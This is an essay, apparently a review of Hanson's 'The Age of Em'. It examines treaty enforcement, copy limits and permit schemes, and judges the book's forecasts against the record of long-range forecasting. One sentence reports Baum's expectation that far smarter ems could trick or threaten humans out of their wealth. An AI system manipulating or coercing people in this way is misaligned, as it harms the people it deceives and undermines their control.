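Someone who puts each of these protections at 50 percent must accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Getting that minimum below 1 percent requires putting each one at about 78 percent or more. Such high probabilities are harder to justify than they seem, because the later ones assume that the earlier protections have failed. For example, a world that couldn't form a government would probably be worse than average at making treaties.

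A defensive advantage would change Hanson's forecast less than Assadi's. If defense were easy, a cautious country could ban ems and survive next to a much richer em city. Its people would then have chosen their own future. But nearly all ems would live in the city, so a forecast about the typical em could still be right.

As an example of coordination without a government, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who were using up their fish in the 1970s. They limited the number of licenses, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for starting spots. Each boat moved over one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the system themselves. This was easy because a fisher could see if another boat was in his spot, whereas an inspector can't tell what a computer is running by looking at the building.

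A city may also have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. Similarly, a city might be unable to prove that it had no illegal ems without exposing its companies' secrets.

Ems could make illegal copies easier to detect. Hanson's book describes a device called a safe, in which two temporary copies examine secret evidence and send out only a yes or a no. A treaty organization could similarly send a copy of an inspector into a data center to look at everything, report only whether it found illegal ems, and then end. Hanson also expects most ems to fear theft of their minds and to work hard to prevent unauthorized copying. Clans would therefore have their own reasons to keep track of copies, so surveillance may be easier in his world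 than he suggests.

A determined city could still cheat. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest and the Nuclear Threat Initiative challenged programmers to write warhead inspection software that looked innocent but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data the test examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. An em inspector would be even easier to fool, because Hanson says ems sometimes can't tell a simulation from reality. A city that controlled the inspector's computer could show it a simulated data center with no illegal ems.

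Countries also have to believe that others will keep their promises. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that parties to environmental treaties deposit large sums that they lose if they cheat, and Assadi suggests extending this to other agreements. Deposits might work if ems brought moderate growth. But a region that expected to grow a thousandfold in ten months could lose any deposit it was able to pay and still gain far more than it lost.

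### Taboos and human owners

Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer who reviewed the book, wondered whether copying yourself might become taboo, as teenage pregnancy is now. Hanson replied that workers' productivity was usually very low before the industrial era, despite taboos against having children.

The historical evidence supports Kingsland a little more than that suggests. For several centuries before industry, women in northwestern Europe typically married in their mid-twenties, and a tenth or more never married, partly because custom required a couple to be able to support a household before marrying. This reduced births and probably helped keep wages above those in much of the world.

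But a taboo on copying would have to be much stricter than a taboo on early marriage. Europe's population would have been only slightly larger a generation later if one couple in a hundred had ignored the custom and had ten children. Em clans that ignored the taboo and doubled every month would grow from one percent of all ems to a majority in seven months.

Ems would have a selfish reason to support the taboo. Suppose the clans in one trade charge $3.50 an hour for labor that costs them $3.20, and each 1 percent cut in the number of workers raises the wage by half a percent. If every clan made 10 percent fewer copies, the wage would rise to about $3.68 and their total profit by over 40 percent. But a small clan that broke the agreement while the others kept it would make 58 percent more profit than before the agreement. Each clan would therefore want a limit but have a reason to evade it,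 so the clans would probably need someone outside the trade to enforce it.

Caplan thinks humans could stop the competition because they would start out owning everything. On Bet On It, he describes them as "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and on Econlib he expects them to keep control of politics and business as long as ems are robot-like. In a reply that Caplan quotes in a separate Econlib post (2016), Hanson agrees that humans could own most of the em world for a while and decide how to spend its spare resources. Bill Woolsey, a reader of that post, asked why humans in that position would let ems multiply until the ems had used up nearly everything.

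One obstacle to a limit on the number of ems is that no single owner controls the total. An owner who runs one more em keeps the profit, while the resulting fall in wages is spread across the world. Most owners would also welcome lower wages, because they would pay wages rather than earn them. Support for a limit would come mainly from people who had lost their jobs and owned few shares. They might have enough votes to pass one, but if a parliament took three months to do so, ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through 250 years in that time.

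Caplan is probably right that humans could make the rules, at least at first. But they might not choose rules that reduce competition, since the wealthiest humans would gain the most from competition.

Even ordinary regulation, one of the bottlenecks on Caplan's list, could last and change which ems do well. Hanson says the book is mostly about what happens after people have overcome such obstacles. That is a fair way to limit its subject, but it leaves out this possibility.

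### Competition prevented, delayed or redirected

Laws that prevented the baseline might still leave much of the predicted psychology in place. Suppose the world has ten billion ems and a law limits how many copies each person can have. Employers would still choose the ablest people available out of eight billion. The last column of the table is for a trait that correlates 0.2 with productivity, as in the earlier example.

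| Copies allowed per person | People copied | Ems above the human average on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 75% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 63% |

A limit of a thousand copies would be drastic and would make the em population far more varied, but three-quarters of ems would still be above average on the trait, compared with 86 percent without the law. The limit would do more to weaken predictions that depend on poverty. Employers who needed ten million different people, or a billion, would soon run out of those willing to work for almost nothing, so wages would rise and Hanson would have less reason to expect a return to the values of farmers.

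If a ban only delayed ems, the effect would depend on how long it lasted. Hanson argued in 1994 that computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the first legal uploads could run faster and make more copies before anyone else caught up. Even fewer people might then supply the whole workforce, and the change would be more sudden. A much longer delay would undermine the forecast differently, by giving researchers time to learn how brains work. Engineers could then redesign ems instead of copying brains whole.

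Governments might also require permits for copying, and how they handed them out would then affect which minds became common. Hanson similarly warns that giving people reproductive power in proportion to their political power would select for people good at getting and keeping political power.

| How governments allocate permits | Ems that would become common |
|---|---|
| Auction | Those whose work earns the most |
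| Lottery | A rough cross-section of those who enter |
| Decisions by officials | Those who are persuasive, well connected or loyal |
| Votes, with one vote per em | Those from clans that already have many copies |

Auctioning permits would leave most of Hanson's profile intact, because the clans with the most productive workers could bid the most, though the government would collect much of the profit. A tax on each em, which Hanson preferred to a ban in 1994, would have a similar effect. If officials chose who received permits, a clan that was 5 percent less productive but won 20 percent more permits would spread at the expense of better workers, and the typical em might then be charming and good at lobbying.

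If each em had a vote, a clan could gain votes by making copies, then use those votes to win more permits. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and suggests giving faster ems more votes, though he says this would require intrusive monitoring. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in many em cities and firms. Political skill could therefore matter a lot even in his baseline, so the difference between a free market and a regulated one may be smaller than it seems.

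### What intervention does to the forecast

Hanson's forecast is conditional, so it would not be wrong if governments restricted copying and ems turned out differently, but it would describe a world that never existed. Metaculus forecasters gave his bet on ems a 3 percent chance. If that is about right, and there is an even chance that governments would effectively restrict copying, the chance of anything like the baseline is about 1.5 percent.

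The condition could also protect the forecast from any evidence against it, because some regulation will always exist and a defender could blame it for almost any failure. Hanson could avoid this by saying in advance which laws would matter and what result would count against him. For instance, if no law limited copying and typical wages stayed at ten times the cost of hardware for several years, he would clearly have been wrong about wages.

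Publishing the forecast might change what happens. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a sound bank can fail because its depositors hear that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. Hanson's argument about permissive regions could be self-fulfilling in the same way. If a small country believed the argument, it would have a reason to allow ems first, and its rivals would have a reason not to fall behind. But readers who found the em world horrifying might demand a ban, which would make the forecast less likely to come true.

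A forecaster can sometimes allow for this. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that if people react to predictions in a regular way, there may be a prediction that stays correct after everyone has read it. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that governments will leave copying unregulated if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p alarms enough people to lower the chance by 0.4p. A forecaster who published 60 percent would make the true chance 36 percent. The prediction that stays correct solves

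p = 0.6 − 0.4p

which gives about 43 percent. To use this method for ems, Hanson would have to know how strongly people would react to his book, and even whether it would alarm more of them than it tempted.

He has tried to influence the outcome, mostly in ways that would make an em economy more likely. In 1994 he advised readers to encourage acceptance of uploads and to help speed up the technology, so that the change would be less sudden. In the book, he recommends faster research on modeling brain cells and closer ties between human and em institutions. He hoped that following this advice would also make that economy more peaceful.

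Better forecasts could eventually make competition a worse guide to the future. *The Choice Transition* lists limited understanding of long-run trends among the main reasons people can't choose between them. It suggests that people who foresaw how later forces would interact, and who gained enough influence, might keep control permanently. Work like Hanson's could help people reach that point by showing them which pressures they'd have to resist. But such work doesn't seem to have had much effect so far. Nearly ten years after Hanson's book came out, Millidge still described a world of many competing AI systems as "fairly underexplored".

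## Is the forecast too detailed to be believed?

Even readers who grant Hanson cheap ems, free copying and light regulation may doubt that anyone could predict the consequences in such detail. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, found it "just weird" that Hanson spends two pages on the swear words people might use in the far future. Bayesian Investor thought it odd that swearing gets more than half as much space as democracy. Baum suggested treating the book as an encyclopedia, since its topics range from social relations to the effect of earthquakes on em buildings. He also found that it sometimes gets bogged down.

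Alexander also thinks Hanson overstates how well earlier futurists did. Hanson tells his readers "make no mistake, it is possible to forecast the future" and lists several successes. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson didn't address either complaint. He was pleased that Alexander had accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus.

### Hanson's odds

Hanson puts the chance that his book is right in every respect below one in a thousand, but if his key assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations. Without assuming they hold, his estimate was at least 10 percent in 2016 and at least 5 percent by the time of the paperback.

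If the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, 30 percent and 10 percent together imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. That now looks much too high. If we use the 3 percent that Metaculus forecasters gave his bet on ems, the overall chance falls to

0.30 × 0.03 ≈ 0.9%

To get back to 10 percent, the book would have to be useful in about 9 percent of the futures where its assumptions fail. That isn't absurd. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written about brain emulation, argues in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that the economic reasoning is fairly robust, and that it applies to AI as well as to ems because owners could copy either kind of worker. But his argument mostly supports the forecasts about wages and growth. The forecasts about marriage, fatigue and swearing need not apply to an AI system that drafts contracts.

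### Why detail lowers the odds of the whole

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because every future with both events includes the suspension.

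The conjunction fallacy, named by Tversky and Kahneman, is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. An invasion gives two countries a reason to break off relations, so a forecast of both events is easier to believe than a forecast of the break alone, even though it is less likely. A book that explains why ems would be poor, and why poor ems would be religious, can have the same effect on its readers.

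Suppose a forecaster makes twenty independent claims about ems, each with an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

She should still expect to get sixteen right, and she has a 99 percent chance of getting at least twelve right. A reader who rejected each claim because the whole list was unlikely to be right would usually be wrong.

Hanson's "one in a thousand" is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust any single page. A book of a thousand independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, would have less than one chance in 20,000 of being entirely right, but it would probably contain only about ten errors.

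Detail weakens a forecast more when one claim depends on another. For example, Hanson suggests that ems might use temporary mental illness as a social excuse. They would have to want to avoid some obligations, need a polite reason, be unable to plead physical illness, be able to become mentally ill for a short time, and have friends who accepted the excuse. If each of these has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the excuse has only a 33 percent chance of becoming common.

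By this standard, how trivial a prediction sounds is a poor guide to how likely it is. It is fairly safe to predict that ems will swear, because the argument has hardly any steps. An em has a human brain, and humans swear. Predicting which words ems would use takes a longer argument.

### When many claims share a premise

Hanson's claims aren't independent. Many of them depend on which people employers copy, as the dispute over docile ems in Caplan's five-page audit showed. Suppose twenty claims share a premise that has a 70 percent chance of holding. Each claim is 90 percent reliable if the premise holds and 40 percent reliable if it doesn't. The expected number of correct claims is

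0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 8 = 15

Each of the twenty claims, taken alone, has a 75 percent chance of being true. The forecaster will probably get about eighteen right if the premise holds and about eight if it fails, so she is unlikely to get about fifteen. The table compares this with twenty independent claims that are also 75 percent likely.

| | Independent claims | Claims with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
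| Expected number right | 15 | 15 |
| Chance that exactly 15 are right | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that fewer than 12 are right | 4% | 28% |
| Chance that all 20 are right | 0.3% | 8.5% |

Claims that depend on the same premise tend to be true or false together, so the shared premise makes complete success much more likely but also makes a bad failure seven times more likely. Calling such a forecast "three-quarters reliable" would therefore be misleading, even though each claim is three-quarters reliable on its own.

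Consistency among the claims also doesn't show that the premise is sound. If employers copied docile workers, Hanson's claims about em friendships, clans and excuses would still be consistent, but most of them would be wrong. It makes more sense to examine the premise. Caplan made much the same point on Econlib, where he wished Hanson had spent vastly more time defending his foundations against the alternatives.

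### What detail is good for

Detail can expose inconsistencies in a forecast. A vague futurist could predict that minds on Earth will run a thousand times faster than ours and chat with friends on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so an em running at that speed would wait about 43 subjective minutes for each reply. A forecaster who works out the delay has to give up the conversation or slow down the em.

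Detail also makes mistakes easier to find. Baum could object to Hanson's evidence for large em cities because Hanson had named the article he relied on. Vaguer forecasts are harder to check. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes an example in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

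Hanson gives so much detail because he thinks people imagine the future too abstractly, as a simple utopia or dystopia. He wanted his scenario to sound less like a comic book and more like "a typical history text or business casebook". Sandberg, on aleph.se, agrees that the detail makes readers take the scenario more seriously. Both connect the idea to construal level theory. That theory has replicated badly, but an author can see without it that most pictures of the future leave out everyday economic details, such as who pays the rent.

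But vivid detail also causes the conjunction fallacy. Sandberg explains that professional scenario writers address this problem by writing several scenarios, so that each illustrates part of a range and readers don't take any of them as the forecast. Hanson wrote only one scenario, so he can't give that answer. He says instead that his scenario is a useful guide to a large cloud of similar ones.

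Whether the forecast is too detailed to be believed depends on how quickly its predictions change as its central assumptions are varied. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes in the assumptions that would transform the result, such as a change that would make em lives precious. In the earlier examples, a cap of a thousand copies per person left most of the personality profile in place, but a 15 percent change in a tweaked worker's output was enough to replace Hanson's sociable professional with someone who thinks only about contracts.

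### Would another author reach the same answers?

Hanson told Fitch that anyone who builds a large, integrated work alone risks losing touch with reality. His safeguard is to be contrarian only in taking one big assumption and working out its details, and otherwise to apply standard results. If this worked perfectly, another social scientist using the same assumption and the same literature should write roughly the same book.

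Baum doubts Hanson's forecast. He writes that "different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic", and he sees Hanson's personal tastes in the pages on prediction markets and combinatorial auctions, which have little to do with ems. He gets the impression that Hanson wishes society today were more efficient and has written that wish into the em world.

Hanson, Baum and Caplan all start with cheap ems in a competitive economy, but they reach different forecasts for humans. Hanson thinks that humans who own part of the em economy could stay rich. Baum finds this too optimistic. He expects humans to die out or barely scrape by, because ems so much smarter than humans could trick or threaten them out of their wealth. Caplan expects humans to own everything and remain in charge.

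Disagreement of this kind puts a limit on accuracy. When two authors give incompatible answers to a question, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share *a* of the questions, then

average accuracy ≤ (1 + a) / 2

So if two equally qualified authors agreed on half the details, their average accuracy could be at most 75 percent, and only if every answer they agreed on was correct. Nobody has tested how often independent forecasters would agree about ems, but it would be easy. A publisher could give five economists Hanson's assumptions, have them answer the same fifty questions separately, and compare their answers. Agreement wouldn't prove the answers true, since economists share training and prejudices, but five different answers to a question would show that the method couldn't settle it.

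### What would count as "usefully informed"?

Hanson's 30 percent could mean a 30 percent chance that the book turns out useful as a whole, or that it would help with 30 percent of the situations ems face. He also doesn't say how useful it would have to be to count. A generous reader could call the book a success for correctly predicting low em wages, while a strict one could call it a failure for wrongly predicting that em lawyers would be religious.

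Forecasting researchers have a standard way to be more exact. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, mainly use the Brier score, which is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives 80 percent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.64.

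A score means little without a baseline to compare it to. Muehlhauser lists the lack of one among the main reasons we can learn so little from past long-range forecasts, since a forecaster can always look good by sticking to easy questions. For ems, a natural baseline would be the guesses of educated people who know that cheap ems are coming but have never read Hanson. Hanson's book would then be useful if its probabilities scored better than their guesses.

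Suppose Hanson gave 80 percent to each of twenty claims, and the people who hadn't read him gave 60 percent.

| Claims that come true | Hanson's average score | Baseline's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If fourteen of Hanson's twenty claims were right, readers would have learned nothing from him on balance, even though that would seem like a good score. If only eight were right, readers would have done better with their own guesses. If the twenty claims shared the premise in the earlier example, the book would probably help readers about 70 percent of the time and mislead them the other 30 percent.

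A fair rule would also need to weight the claims. If every claim counted equally, dozens of safe claims about swearing could outweigh a mistake about wages. Hanson would have to say in advance which claims matter most and give a probability for each, but he has given one only for the book as a whole. His "at least 30 percent" is an honest expression of modesty, but nobody can check it until he does this.

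### How well long-range forecasters have done

As evidence that forecasting works, Hanson cites the steady fall in the cost of solar cells and batteries. He also says the people behind Xanadu, an early hypertext project he worked on, anticipated key aspects of the Web. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments on this subject are anecdotal, with optimists listing accurate forecasts and pessimists listing failures. Hanson's argument is better than that because he also cites three collections of predictions that people later checked.

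The oldest forecast is by John Watkins, who predicted in 1900 what life would be like in 2000. Hanson says Watkins did a good job on many basic features. Alexander went through all 28 predictions and judged only eight to be even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephones that could reach anywhere in the world and cameras that could send pictures across it. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, pneumatic tubes to deliver shopping, and a two-day voyage to England on a cross between a submarine and a hovercraft.

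Eight out of 28 is poor, but we have no baseline for 1900. A contemporary might have thought it very unlikely that pictures would be sent across the world, so Watkins may deserve more credit for predicting it than the total suggests. Alexander's main point still stands, however. Of all Hanson's examples, only Watkins's tried to describe a society as broadly as *The Age of Em* does, and most of what he wrote was wrong. The others looked only ten to thirty years ahead, mostly at simple quantities.

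Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred "very likely" innovations in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Albright (2002) had eight experts rate them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* The experts scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for "What were they thinking?", and Albright counted it as accurate if its average score was 2 or better (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45 percent passed. Cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers scored very well, and human hibernation scored very badly.

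Hanson calls this book "particularly accurate", and reports that it was 80 percent correct on computers and communication and 50 percent correct on other technology. The first figure matches Albright's. But Albright found that no other field was more than 50 percent correct, so Hanson has presented an upper limit as the result. He also leaves out how confident the two men were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser compares it with their separate list of "less likely" innovations and concludes that they did expect about that many to come true. If so, they were right half as often as they expected.

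In the third and largest collection, analysts working for the US Defense Department took 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Hanson correctly reports that the forecasts did better than random guesses. But Muehlhauser doesn't find the random baseline convincing, and beating random guesses is a low bar.

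*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), from an earlier round of the same project, covered about 300 forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the event was predicted had a significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted time, so a 1990 forecast of a machine for 2000 succeeded if the machine appeared between 1997 and 2003.

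This is a harsh test for Hanson, who mostly says what would happen and not when. An expert who correctly predicted a machine but got its date wrong by ten years would have failed it. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting its date.

Later reviews are more encouraging. Muehlhauser's employer commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covers 435 predictions about technology and other subjects, all made at least ten years ahead. The predictions beat uninformed guesses at every time range, and those made more than twenty years ahead did no worse than the rest. Predictions based on trends beat expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate, which counts somewhat against a method that starts with economics, although it is easier to predict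 that a glut of workers will lower wages than to predict a country's output in twenty years.

Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. One of the five sources of these forecasts was an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer, so even detailed fiction can apparently do well when its author knows the subject. But the standard was fairly easy to meet, because a forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale, or used it experimentally.

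Tetlock and colleagues studied harder questions. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 the researchers could score the answers. On both topics, accuracy fell as the forecast period lengthened, about two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear status.

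| Topic | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly knew something useful about the next 25 years, but experts on borders did no better than anyone else. The samples were small, with only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the researchers had chosen questions about things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast that far ahead.

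### Forecasting machines and forecasting people

Nearly all these forecasts are about whether a machine will exist, how large a quantity will be, or what a government will do. Hanson assumes the machine will exist and predicts its effects on people, and predictions of that kind have a worse record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did no better in their own specialty than outside it.

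The historian Jill Lepore found the same pattern in a 1968 book of predictions for 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports her conclusion that people had invented most of the machines the book predicted, but that most of those machines had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". If ems follow that pattern, a forecaster in 2016 might have had a better chance of predicting whether they would exist than how they would live.

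There is very little evidence about forecasts of character and values. Mullins sorted predictions into technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources, with no category for what people would be like. One of Albright's nine fields was lifestyle, where no more than 50 percent of the forecasts were right, but all his forecasts were of innovations. Kott and Perconti mention forecasters who in 1981 considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and correctly predicted whether 13 of them would happen within thirty years. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 5 percent of the time, but the scenarios were about how a health service would develop rather than how its patients would think.

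Watkins made one prediction about what people would admire. He wrote that anyone unable to walk ten miles at a stretch would "be regarded as a weakling". Keynes expected people to lose their respect for the love of money. Both were wrong, but two cases are too few to give a success rate, and the social scientists in the forecasting tournament predicted attitudes only a year ahead.
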